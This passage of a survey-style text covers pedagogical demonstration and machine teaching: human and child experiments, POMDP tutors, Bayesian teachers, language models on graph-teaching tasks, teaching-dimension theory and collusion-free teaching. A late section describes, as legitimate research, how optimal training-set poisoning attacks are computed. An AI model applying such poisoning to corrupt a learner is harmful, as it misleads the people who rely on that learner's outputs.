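To test whether this helps human learners, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the tile demonstrations. Some demonstrations were made to show the task, and others came from people who were just doing it. For each kind, the researchers told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate and told the others nothing. Deliberate showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement about a colour by 1.5, and being told that the demonstration was communicative multiplied them by 1.14 (p < .05). An observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time with deliberate showing, or about 82% after being told.

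Being told that the demonstrator was teaching raised people's confidence by 3.57 points on the rating scale, and seeing a deliberate demonstration raised it by 3.34. Being told therefore increased confidence about as much as better evidence did, but improved accuracy much less. Its effect on confidence did not depend detectably on whether the demonstrator really had been teaching.

In the experiment with jumper tiles, deliberate showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer among 320 observers, but telling observers that the demonstrator was deliberately showing had no significant effect (p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest that this information added little because observers chose between two possible answers instead of eight reward functions.

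Being addressed by a teacher may matter more to children. In an experiment Butler and Markman published in 2012, an adult who was tidying a table put a block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had said nothing or had seemed to drop the block by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

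Putting a block on paperclips does nothing to tidy a table, so an observer who thinks the adult is only tidying has to treat the action as noise. An observer who thinks the adult is teaching can explain it, and can also infer that the adult wanted the magnetism to be noticed. Király, Csibra and Gergely found a related effect in 2013 with infants who watched an adult switch on a light with the head. When the adult addressed the infants first, they copied the head movement more if the adult's hands were free than if they were clutching a blanket. Without the greeting, the study detected no such difference. The model reproduces both patterns over a range of settings, though Ho and colleagues already knew the results when they built it.

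### Simulated teachers and learners

Artificial learners can gain from the same kind of demonstration. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained pairs of simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in any of 35 configurations. Many movements fit several goals. If the red and green blocks are already together, moving the blue block next to the green one may also put it next to the red one. A teacher who wants only blue and green together does better to move the green block to the blue one.

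The researchers trained a naive teacher only to reach its goals. A pedagogical teacher earned an extra reward whenever it could use Bayes' theorem and its own policy to infer its goal from its trajectory. The researchers tested both teachers on 500 pairs of goals that a single movement could satisfy. The naive teacher's demonstrations failed to separate the two goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's. A literal learner used its own policy to infer the teacher's goals. A pragmatic learner did the same but also earned a reward for recognising its own goals.

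| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

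When demonstrations were scarce, replacing the literal learner helped more than replacing the naive teacher, and replacing both helped most. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, even a literal learner taught by a naive teacher reached nearly all the goals.

The pragmatic learner, however, differs from a trusting learner because it never considers that someone might have chosen a demonstration to help it. Practice at acting in recognisable ways sharpens its own policy, which it then uses to interpret the teacher. The teacher also has no model of the learner and relies on what it would infer itself from a demonstration. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues name both omissions as limitations of their work.

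### When showing fails

An observer can mistake a detour meant to teach for a preference. The tile models allow orange to be either safe or dangerous, but it could also be worth a point, which would give a doer a reason to keep stepping on it. Suppose a doer turns back on to an orange tile 1% of the time if it is dangerous, 10% if it is merely safe, and 60% if it is rewarding. An observer who starts with equal priors and sees a teacher turn back once to show that the tile is safe would give "rewarding" a probability of about 85% and the truth, "merely safe", only 14%.

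None of the tile experiments could have detected a learner mistaking a detour for a preference. The IRL algorithm could not assign positive weights, and Ho and colleagues asked their human observers only whether each colour was safe or dangerous. Their evidence that showing a task teaches better than just doing it therefore comes from learners who could not make this mistake.

A demonstrator who foresaw the problem could cross the orange tile on a route no longer than the alternative, but would need to know which explanations the observer will consider. Ho, Littman and colleagues acknowledge in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* that their model treats the observer's changes of belief as certain and fully known, which is seldom true.

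The demonstrator could also say that orange is safe, which works if both parties see the same orange. *Show or Tell?* reports that in a cooperative teaching game, differences in perception harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A learner whose screen shows the orange tiles as grey can't use the sentence but can still see where the demonstrator walked. However, it would be much harder to show by walking across a grid than to say that purple tiles are half as bad as cyan ones.

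## Teaching a learner whose knowledge is hidden

To choose between walking across the orange tile and telling the learner about it, a demonstrator needs to know what the learner can see and what it already believes. The teachers in the models so far had that information, or acted as if they did. A maths tutor meeting a new pupil has to infer it from the pupil's answers, and asking questions leaves less time for explaining. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent this trade-off by treating the pupil's knowledge as the hidden part of the state.

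### Lessons, tests and answers

In a teaching POMDP, the actions are lessons and tests, and the observations are the student's answers. The teacher's belief b assigns a probability to each possible state of the student's knowledge. A lesson can change that state, whereas a test only changes b.

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, built an automated tutor this way. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, later rebuilt it with Rafferty's help and wrote out its formulas. In one task, the letters A to F stand for the numbers 0 to 5, and the student has to learn which of the 720 possible mappings is correct. The tutor can show an example such as "B + F = 5", set a quiz such as "A + C = ?", or ask a question and then correct the answer. It tries to minimise the total time these actions take a student, counting 7.0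 seconds for an example, 6.6 for a quiz and 12.0 for a question with feedback.

Suppose A and C add up to 5. The tutor gives the student a 50% chance of having the right mapping and divides the other 50% equally among the 719 wrong ones. About one in five of the wrong mappings also gives 5. If the student answers at random 1.9% of the time, a correct answer raises the tutor's probability for the right mapping from 50% to 83%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 2%.

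To predict what a lesson will do, the tutor also needs a model of how students learn. Rafferty and colleagues tried three:

- A memoryless student believes one mapping at a time. When an example contradicts it, the student jumps to a random mapping that fits that example and ignores all the earlier ones.
- A student with memory does the same, but the new mapping must also fit the last two lessons.
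- A continuous student gives every mapping a probability and rules out those that conflict with an example.

In all three models, the student sometimes ignores an example or slips when answering, and lessons never change how the student learns. Otherwise the models differ greatly. Even the most informative equations, such as one in which two letters add up to 1, fit 48 of the 720 mappings. A memoryless student who switches mappings after seeing such an equation has a 1 in 48 chance of picking the right mapping, however many equations came before, but a continuous student can learn the whole mapping from a handful of examples.

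### Planning two moves ahead

The tutor gives an action a the expected cost

Q(b, a) = C(a) + γ Σ P(z | b, a) V(b′)

C(a) is the time the action takes, z is a possible answer, b′ is the tutor's belief after that answer, and γ is the discount factor. V(b′) is the expected discounted time still needed if the tutor continues from b′ with the best next action. Calculating this to the end of the lesson would take far too long, so the tutor looks only two moves ahead and considers a few randomly chosen equations at each move. It roughly estimates the time needed after that as ten times the duration of the quickest action, multiplied by the probability that the student does not yet have the right mapping. In the letter task, that is 66 seconds times this probability.

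A tutor that planned only one move ahead would have little reason to set a quiz. A quiz takes 6.6 seconds and, on average, leaves the tutor's estimate of the probability of mastery unchanged. An example takes 0.4 seconds longer, which is worthwhile if it raises that probability by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A quiz becomes useful only when the answer might change what the tutor does next, and the tutor has to plan at least two moves ahead to take that into account. But the tutor can also choose a quiz simply because it is the quickest action, once it expects that no example will help.

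The tutor needs another shortcut for the continuous student, because probability can be spread over the 720 mappings in infinitely many ways. It tracks at most 16 of these distributions and drops the least likely.

### How much time this saves

Rafferty and colleagues report that planning sped up learning relative to their baselines, in simulations and experiments with people. The second task in their study was a number game, in which students learn a rule such as "multiples of 7" or "64 to 83" from numbers labelled as inside or outside it. Brückner and Nioche repeated only the simulations. They paired each tutor with each kind of student 50 times, and stopped a lesson after 120 actions if the student still had not learned the mapping. These are their results for the letter task, with median times in seconds and the share of lessons that failed:

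| Tutor | Memoryless student | Student with memory | Continuous student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks actions at random | 937 (50% failed) | 111 (0%) | 69 (0%) |
| Shows the most informative example | 462 (32%) | 42 (0%) | 42 (0%) |
| Plans for a memoryless student | 313 (22%) | 63 (0%) | 42 (0%) |
| Plans for a student with memory | 466 (18%) | 42 (0%) | 42 (0%) |
| Plans for a continuous student | 795 (96%) | 42 (26%) | 42 (0%) |

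Compared with random actions, planning for the right kind of student cut the time by about two fifths for continuous students and by two thirds for memoryless ones. But random actions are an easy baseline to beat. With students who had any memory, a tutor that always showed the most informative example and never asked a question did as well as the tutors that planned.

The number game raises the same doubt. In the original simulations, the planners easily beat the tutor that showed the most informative examples, but in the replication they had no clear advantage over it. For the rule "64 to 83" and a student with memory, that simpler tutor's median time was 12 seconds in the replication and about 230 in the original. Brückner and Nioche could recover only 6,354 of the original 6,412 rules and did not enforce the original three-second limit on planning, but it is unclear whether either difference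 explains the gap. The evidence that planning beats haphazard teaching is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats a good choice of examples.

### When the tutor overestimates the student

The tutor that planned for a continuous student failed to teach 96% of memoryless students. Its median lesson lasted 794.8 seconds, which works out to 7 examples and 113 quizzes. After a few examples, the tutor calculated that the student almost certainly had the correct mapping, and from then on it chose the quickest action, a quiz. Quizzes give the student no new information, so a student who had the wrong mapping at that point kept it.

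The tutor should have corrected its belief after the wrong answers, and its settings suggest why it did not. It starts again only if an answer had a probability below 0.5% under every possibility it is tracking. But it is set to assume that students answer at random 12% of the time, spread over nine possible answers, so even when it is sure that the student knows the mapping, it gives each wrong answer a probability of 1.3%. It can therefore treat even a hundred mistakes in a row as random slips. The most obvious evidence comes from a separate test, which checks after every three actions whether the student has finished. Brückner and Nioche criticise the design for not using the results to correct the tutor's belief.

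Underestimating the student did much less harm. The tutor that planned for a memoryless student took 63 seconds instead of 42 to teach a student with some memory, and lost no time with a continuous one. In the number game, it taught "64 to 83" to both students in 24 seconds, when 12 would have been enough. For the harder rule "multiples of 4, minus 1", it taught a student with memory in a median of 48 seconds and never failed, while the tutor that planned for a continuous student took 230 seconds and failed 18% of the time.

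This is a reason to keep checking what a student knows, and people seem inclined to do so. In *Ask or Tell*, participants helped a student build a tower of coloured blocks and could either ask questions or give instructions. They favoured asking questions more than an algorithm that solved the equivalent POMDP did, even at an economic cost. The extra questions are a waste if the teacher has the right model of the student, but they are a small loss that protects a teacher whose model may be wrong. They only help if the teacher is willing to believe the answers, as the 113 quizzes show.

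### Watching the learner first

A teacher can also learn about a student without asking anything. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gave a simulated teacher the model of the learner that Caselles-Dupré's earlier robot teacher lacked. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else wants, believes or can perceive. Here the teacher watches a learner move around a simple grid, then chooses a demonstration to help it in a more complicated one. The teacher does not know the learner's goal g or its field of view v. After each action a, it updates its belief about both:

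b′(g, v) ∝ b(g, v) π(a | g, v, b_v)

b_v is what a learner with field of view v would believe about the grid by then, and π is the teacher's model of how such a learner acts.

Suppose a learner wants either a green key or a purple one and is either short-sighted or far-sighted, with all four combinations equally likely. It walks past a green key that only a far-sighted learner could have seen. A far-sighted learner that wanted the green key would do this 5% of the time, and the other three kinds would do it half the time. The probability that the learner is far-sighted and wants the green key drops from 25% to 3%, and the other three rise to 32% each. If the learner wants the green key, there is now about a 91% chance that it is short-sighted, though the teacher has not learned much about which key it wants.

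The teacher then picks the demonstration d with the highest expected value,

U(d) = Σ b(g, v) R(d, g, v) − c(d)

where R is the reward the learner would earn after seeing the demonstration and c is the cost of giving it, which grows with its length. In the example, say that a learner in the second grid earns 0.9 if it can see its key from afar or has been shown where it is, and 0.4 if it has to search. Showing each key costs 0.1. Showing both keys is worth 0.70, showing one is worth 0.64 and showing nothing is worth 0.58, so the teacher shows both. If it had watched for longer and become sure that the learner was short-sighted and wanted the green key, it could have shown just that one, for a value of 0.80.

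In the simulations, learners did better with this teacher than with one that treated all learners alike. The advantage grew when the teacher started with a more accurate prior or saw more of the learner's behaviour. Grislain and colleagues took the idea partly from a 2018 study by Gweon and others, in which children demonstrated a toy to another child. The children doing the teaching showed only some of the toy's functions if they had seen the other child play with a similar toy, and all of them if they had not.

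A teacher can teach badly if it leaves out a possibility that turns out to be true. If the teacher in the example assumes that every learner is far-sighted, it will be 91% sure that the learner wants the purple key, and it will show nothing because far-sighted learners need no help. A short-sighted learner that wants the green key then earns 0.4, half the value of a suitable demonstration after subtracting its cost. Watching the learner for longer cannot correct the teacher's mistake, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability from zero. Grislain and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the teacher always considers the true goal and field of view.

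### One path, one edge

The graph-teaching task tests whether people reason about a learner in this way. A learner starts at the top of a graph and moves down along its edges, collecting the points at each node. It knows only some of the edges and takes the best path it knows. The teacher sees the whole graph, the points and the one path the learner took, and can reveal a single edge before the learner tries again.

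Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, used the task to separate teachers who think about what the learner knows, which psychologists call mentalizing, from those who follow a rule of thumb. The ideal mentalizer is the Bayes-optimal teacher, which gives an edge x the value

U(x; ζ) = Σ P(K | ζ) [ V(K ∪ {x}) − V(K) ]

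ζ is the path the learner took, K is a set of edges it might know, and V is the number of points on the best path through those edges. The teacher infers from the path what the learner is likely to know, then averages how much the extra edge would help. The main rule of thumb, the reward heuristic, simply adds up the points at the two ends of an edge and ignores the learner.

In a small made-up graph, the start leads to a left node and a right node, neither worth any points. The left node leads to an end worth 5 points, and the right node leads to two ends worth 9 and 8. The learner goes left and earns 5. It clearly knows the two edges it used, which leaves three edges it may or may not know, and so eight possible combinations. If it had known the edge to the right node and either edge beyond it, it would have gone right, which rules out three combinations. In four of the remaining five,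 the learner does not know the edge to the right node. In the fifth, it knows that edge but neither of the edges beyond it.

Revealing the edge from the start to the right node gains 4 points in two of the five cases, 3 in another and nothing in the other two, an average of 2.2 if all five are equally likely. Revealing the edge to the 9 gains 4 points in only one case, an average of 0.8. The reward heuristic still picks the edge to the 9, because it rates that edge 9 and the edge from the start 0. The researchers give each choice a teaching score, which is its value divided by the value of the best available edge. The heuristic's choice scores 0.8 / 2.2, or about 0.36.

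In Harootonian and colleagues' first experiment, some people taught like mentalizers and others as if following a heuristic. Their average scores formed two clusters, as you would expect from such a mixture. A heuristic need not involve points. *NSF GRFP Research Plan Fall 2016* (2016), a fellowship proposal, suggests that some people might just teach the way they were taught. Mentalizing takes effort, and in a second, preregistered experiment, people used either it or a heuristic depending on the environment.

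A third preregistered experiment tried to change how people taught. Some participants practised on graphs where the reward heuristic picks the best edge, and others on graphs where it fails. Everyone then took a test on graphs where it fails. With no other help, those who had practised on graphs where the heuristic works relied on it more and did worse. Some participants also marked three edges during practice that the learner probably did not know. They taught better, even in the test, where they no longer marked edges. Marking the edges next to the most points, by contrast, made people more likely to follow the heuristic. The split between the two kinds of teacher therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, what people pay attention to rather than a fixed ability.

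Brain imaging also suggests that teachers think about what learners believe. Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they chose examples to help learners answer multiple-choice questions. They found that the teachers represented learners' beliefs in brain regions used for thinking about other people's minds (*Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*).

### Language models on the same graphs

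*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* tests twelve language models, the newest from 2025, on the same graphs. In each run, a model worked through 40 graphs without feedback, and the researchers treated each run as a separate teacher. Most runs scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher and level with the better human teachers, with little sign of the lower-scoring cluster found among humans. Most models also scored worse on the graphs that people found hard. For seven models, the correlation with human scores across graphs was between 0.76 and 0.89, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

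The researchers then compared several possible explanations of each run's choices. These included the reward heuristic, the Bayes-optimal teacher, weaker Bayesian teachers, such as one that ignores the learner's path, and strategies that treat the graph as a puzzle with no learner in it. The Bayes-optimal teacher explained most models' choices best. The high teaching scores already partly imply this result, because they are measured against the Bayes-optimal teacher. A model that scores near the maximum must mostly pick the edges that this teacher would pick.

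The extra steps that had changed human teaching did not have the same effect on the models. When asked, the models were good at marking three edges that the learner probably did not know, but their teaching on the test graphs did not reliably improve. Several got worse after the extra steps, especially after marking the edges with the most points. In some models, this happened even during practice, right after they had marked the edges. Many models were already close to the maximum, which left little room to improve but does not explain why some got worse. The paper suggests that models may treat the marking as just another instruction, with no bearing on their next choice.

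High scores do not establish that a model works out what the learner knows. It could have learned a rule for choosing good edges directly from paths and points. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* proposes testing this with learners that behave in unfamiliar ways. In the made-up graph, for example, the experimenter could tell the teacher that the learner always goes left out of habit and will switch only if someone points out the way to a specific prize. The path would then give no evidence about which edges the learner knows. A teacher that reasons about the learner should change its choice, while one that follows a fixed rule would reveal the same edge as before.

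## Finding the smallest set of lessons for a learning algorithm

When the learner is a computer program, a teacher who knows its algorithm can calculate what any set of examples would teach it. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) therefore treats the teacher's task as a search for the best set.

### Risk, cost and the learner's algorithm

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as

minimise over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

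D is the training set, A is the learner's algorithm, and θ̂ is the model that A produces from D. The risk measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target, θ*, for example as a squared distance. The cost is often the number of examples, but it can also count some examples more heavily, such as those a human student would find hard to absorb. The weight η sets how much accuracy the teacher will give up for a shorter lesson. A teacher can also minimize the cost while keeping the risk below a limit, or minimize the risk with a limit on the cost. The same formula applies when the learner infers a reward function from demonstrations.

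A teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In an example from the same overview, a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points at or above the threshold are positive, points below it are negative, and the learner accepts any threshold that fits its examples. If the examples are n random points, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so the learner needs about 1,000 of them. If the learner can pick points and ask for their labels, it needs only about 10 questions, because asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples, such as 0.2995 labelled negative and 0.3005 labelled positive. For an error of one in a billion, the learner would need about a billion random points or 30 questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples.

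The best training set depends on the algorithm as much as on the target. Suppose a learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin, and the target is y = x. For ordinary least squares, any single point on the line other than the origin is enough. Ridge regression, a common variant, pulls the slope towards zero with a strength λ, and from a single point (x, y) it learns the slope xy/(x² + λ). With λ = 1, the true example (1, 1) gives a slope of 1/2, while (1, 2), which is not on the line, gives exactly 1. The shortest lesson that teaches the exact slope therefore contains a false example. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may do this a lying teacher, and remark that this may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher could come close by choosing a larger x, since (10, 10) gives a slope of 0.99.

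If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but does not know λ, no finite training set is certain to teach a nonzero slope exactly, because the same data produce a different slope for each λ. The example (1, 2) gives the correct slope of 1 when λ = 1, but 2/3 when λ = 2. A teacher who must show the same examples to a class of learners with different values of λ has the same problem, and can only minimise the worst student's error or the average error. A learner can sometimes correct the error itself. If it has λ = 2 and knows that the teacher assumed λ = 1, it can replace (1, 2) with (1, 3) and get the correct slope.

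If the learner is a complete black box, the teacher can only try training sets, observe the resulting risk, and adjust. The order of the examples can matter too, because many algorithms update after each one. The perceptron, for instance, shifts its boundary whenever it misclassifies an example. Zhu and colleagues report that this kind of learner is theoretically guaranteed to converge much faster when examples far from the boundary come first. The threshold learner needed only the two points closest to the boundary, but it received both at once.

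### Ten mushrooms

The teaching dimension that Goldman and Kearns introduced is a special case of this optimisation. The cost is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if the examples rule out every concept except the target and infinite otherwise.

Suppose there are ten kinds of mushroom and at most one is poisonous. The learner chooses among eleven concepts, one for each kind that might be poisonous and one for "none". A teacher can teach that the seventh kind is poisonous by showing just that kind with its label, which rules out every other concept. To teach that none is poisonous, the teacher has to show all ten, because after nine safe kinds the tenth could still be poisonous. The teaching dimension is therefore 10, and with n kinds it is n.

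That is a strange score for a class in which ten of the eleven concepts need only one example. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) studied learners that expect a cooperative teacher and can manage with fewer examples. One measure for such learners is the recursive teaching dimension, which *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* describes using layers of concepts. The first layer contains the concepts that are easiest to teach, the next contains the easiest of those that remain, and so on until every concept has a layer. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples any concept needs once the earlier layers are removed. Here the ten "poisonous" concepts form the first layer and need one example each. "None" is then the only concept left and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension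 is 1, however many kinds there are.

This works only if the learner knows about the layers. It reasons that the teacher would have shown a poisonous mushroom if there were one, so after seeing a single safe mushroom, or nothing at all, it concludes that none is poisonous. The trusting learner in the toy example similarly concluded that there was no B after seeing only A. The risk is also similar, because if the "teacher" was a passer-by who knew about only one kind, the learner will consider nine untested kinds safe.

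### Keeping teacher and learner from using a code

Once a learner expects certain examples for certain concepts, the teacher and learner could use a secret code, like the demonstrator who could press A with either hand. They could number all the concepts and items, and agree that showing item 5 means concept 5, whatever the item's label. One example would then be enough to convey any concept, but the example would not be evidence for that concept.

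Theorists have no generally accepted definition of such collusion, but most use a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher must label every example correctly, and if the teacher's examples lead the learner to a concept, adding more examples that fit this concept must not change the learner's mind. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that these extra examples only give the concept more support.

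With the mushrooms, a code might use "kind 1 is safe" to mean that kind 2 is poisonous, and "kind 4 is safe" to mean that kind 3 is poisonous. A learner that sees both examples can't follow the rule, because both examples fit each idea and the rule requires the learner to stay with each.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) defines two concepts as clashing if each fits all the examples the teacher uses for the other. It proves that a learner obeying the Goldman and Mathias rule can learn every concept from a teacher exactly when no two concepts clash. The no-clash teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples that avoids clashes, is therefore the lowest number that any scheme obeying the rule can achieve.

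The paper illustrates this with four items arranged in a circle, where each concept consists of two neighbouring items: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. An ordinary learner needs two examples. A learner that expects easy concepts first also needs two, because all four concepts are equally hard. A no-clash teacher needs only one example per concept, such as item 1 for {1, 2}, item 2 for {2, 3}, and so on.

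But item 1 also belongs to {4, 1}, so the learner still has to know which direction the teacher is going around the circle. The reverse direction would avoid clashes just as well, and a learner would get every concept wrong if it assumed that direction instead. The rule excludes codes in which examples have nothing to do with the concept, but it still allows conventions that the teacher and learner must share in advance.

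Theorists also want to know how this minimum compares with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the concepts in a class can label in every possible way. For the mushrooms it is 1, since no concept labels two kinds poisonous. Whether the no-clash teaching dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension has been an open question since Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the no-clash dimension. In April 2026, Liu and Li offered a proof that it cannot for finite classes, but the proof probably contains a mistake. For a class with VC dimension d, they repeatedly remove a concept that d examples can distinguish from all the others remaining. They give only a one-line argument that such a concept always exists. If it did, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension either, because the same procedure works for recursive teaching. However, *Teaching and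 compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) cites classes where the recursive teaching dimension is at least one and a half times as large as the VC dimension.

In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still called the question open in October. They settled it for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each concept is a node together with its direct neighbours. Two examples are always enough for a no-clash teacher, and some networks need two. With only positive examples, the number rises to four. They also proved that deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large networks.

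Private codes also appear in practice. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to choose examples for a student network. One task used pictures of shapes that differed in size, colour, shape and border. To teach "red" with two pictures, a sensible teacher shows two that share only their colour, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. When the researchers trained both networks together, the student learned well, but the teacher never chose such a pair, although random selection did so 36% of the time. When they first trained the student on random examples and then trained the teacher to suit it, the teacher chose such pairs 87% of the time. This procedure amounts to one round of the recursion in Bayesian pedagogy.

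The student has to stay fixed while the teacher learns. When a student was first trained on random examples and both networks were then allowed to adapt, the teacher's choices were no easier to interpret than those from joint training. In tests with people, those who saw examples from the 87% teacher answered 76% of questions about new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples. In a harder task about lines of two typical lengths, people learned 18% of the categories from the teacher's examples and 8% from random ones. Many seem to have assumed that there was only one typical length. Milli and colleagues did not give people any examples from the jointly trained teacher, so the tests show that sensible examples help a little, but do not measure how badly people would learn from a private code between teacher and student.

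### Learners that misjudge examples

The learners so far, apart from the neural networks, never make a mistake when they check whether an example fits a concept. People do. Someone who knows what a prime number is may still take 27 for one, and a learner that discards every concept that seems not to fit could then lose the right one for good. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, give each learner an error rate for every pair of concept and example, and define a good teaching set for it. S is a PAC (probably approximately correct) teaching set for the target c* if

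P[sim(L(S), c*) ≥ q] ≥ p

L(S) is the concept the learner settles on after seeing S, and sim is the share of items on which two concepts agree. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the learner must have at least a 90% chance of ending up with a concept that agrees with the target on at least 95% of items. If the learner will have to apply the concept, a second version of sim also counts the mistakes it will make in doing so.

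The paper compares two kinds of learner. A naive learner ignores its own errors and discards any concept that seems to conflict with an example. ("Naive" here does not mean unaware of being taught.) A prudent learner counts how many examples each concept seems to fit and picks the one with the highest count. Suppose there are two items and two concepts, one containing only item 1 and the other, the target, containing only item 2. The learner misjudges item 1 10% of the time and item 2 20% of the time. The figures are the chances that each learner ends up with only the target. Telle and colleagues calculated them for the prudent learner, and the same method gives those for the naive one.

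| Examples shown | Naive learner | Prudent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Item 2, labelled inside | 64% | 64% |
| Item 1, labelled outside | 81% | 81% |
| Both | 71% | 89% |

A teacher who knows the error rates will show item 1, even though both items would be equally informative to a learner who made no errors. A second example then helps the prudent learner but harms the naive one, who has another chance to discard the target by mistake.

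More examples can sometimes harm the prudent learner too, even when its error rates are below one half and do not depend on the concept, contrary to a theorem stated in the paper. If the error rates in the example are 1% and 40%, item 1 alone succeeds 98% of the time, but adding item 2 lowers this to 83%. The prudent learner counts every example equally, so an unreliable judgement can cancel out a reliable one.

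Finding the best set is slow. The method in the paper tries every set up to the size limit, so the work grows steeply with that limit. From 1,000 possible examples, you can make about 500,000 pairs, 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. Telle and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. If the teacher wants the smallest adequate set and has no size limit, the time roughly doubles with each extra item available. The learner in these proofs makes no errors, so the difficulty comes from searching for a teaching set.

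The study of language models in the same paper used GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. To measure the model's error rates, the researchers asked it 20 times, for each number up to 1,000 and each of the five divisors, whether the number was divisible by that divisor. They then showed it a number divisible by exactly one of the five and asked which one. The error rate on this second test was always below 10% for numbers the model had rarely got wrong in the first, but often above 50% for numbers chosen without regard to those mistakes.

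Two simple rules for choosing a number from the measured error rates produced lessons that failed at most 2% of the time. In this study, the teacher only had to measure the model's mistakes and did not need to know how it learns. The results table wrongly lists 305 as a multiple of 11 and 132 as a multiple of 13, so two of its ten entries contain an error.

The approach worked poorly when a lesson consisted of two numbers, one that the target divides and one that it does not. Sets chosen by the same rules then failed between 39% and 100% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing among five answers. Even the successful lessons come close to repeating the first test, since a model that can already tell which numbers divide 34 has almost nothing left to learn from a lesson that uses 34. Telle and colleagues chose a weak model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes with these divisors.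 The results therefore illustrate the theory but provide little evidence about how best to teach current language models.

### The same search with a false target

In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.3, but someone wants the learner to put it at 0.7. The same method again gives two points, one on either side of 0.7. The label on the lower point is false, but the learner has no way of knowing that.

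Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe an attacker who changes an existing training set D₀ into D, and who has to solve

minimise over D: R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

R measures how far the learner's model is from what the attacker wants, and E measures how much of the data the attacker has changed, since bigger changes are easier to notice. Formally, this differs from the teacher's problem only in the cost, which now depends on changes to data the learner would have received anyway. One of the paper's invented attackers wants to hide a warming trend in the number of days a Wisconsin lake is frozen each year, so the target is a flat line.

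An attacker faces the same difficulties as a teacher because both are solving the same problem. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption. Neither an attacker nor a teacher who does not know λ can be sure of steering a ridge regression to an exact nonzero slope. The calculation may also help defenders, who could work out which data an attacker would be most likely to change and have people check those first. Mei and Zhu leave the design of defences to future work, but they warn that existing "robust learning" methods are not suitable because they assume that the training data are clean and only later data are contaminated.

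We also can't tell a teacher from an attacker by whether the labels are true. The ridge regression teacher used a false example to convey the truth, much as a teacher might hide some data to lead a learner to a true model, and an attacker can mislead a learner using only true examples.

Zhu and colleagues sort the uses of machine teaching on a scale from "angelic" to "adversarial" according to the teacher's intention, but their formula doesn't include that intention. The teacher supplies the target, θ*, and the risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with the result. Replacing the distance from θ* with the learner's error on a set of test questions would tie the risk more closely to the truth, but only if the teacher chose the questions honestly. To test whether the target is good for the learner, the formula would need a term for what the learner wants to do with its model and how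 well the model would serve that purpose. A spam filter has no goals of its own, so the term would have to describe the people whose email it sorts.

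## Choosing demonstrations for a learner that infers goals

A teacher who knows that a learner uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can calculate which demonstrations to give it, but must first decide what the learner should learn. Demonstrations cannot identify the exact reward function, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour because it makes all behaviour equally good. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the fewest demonstrations that let the learner do as well as the teacher, judged by the teacher's reward function. Their learner assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes, but does not know that it is being taught.

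### What a choice of route reveals

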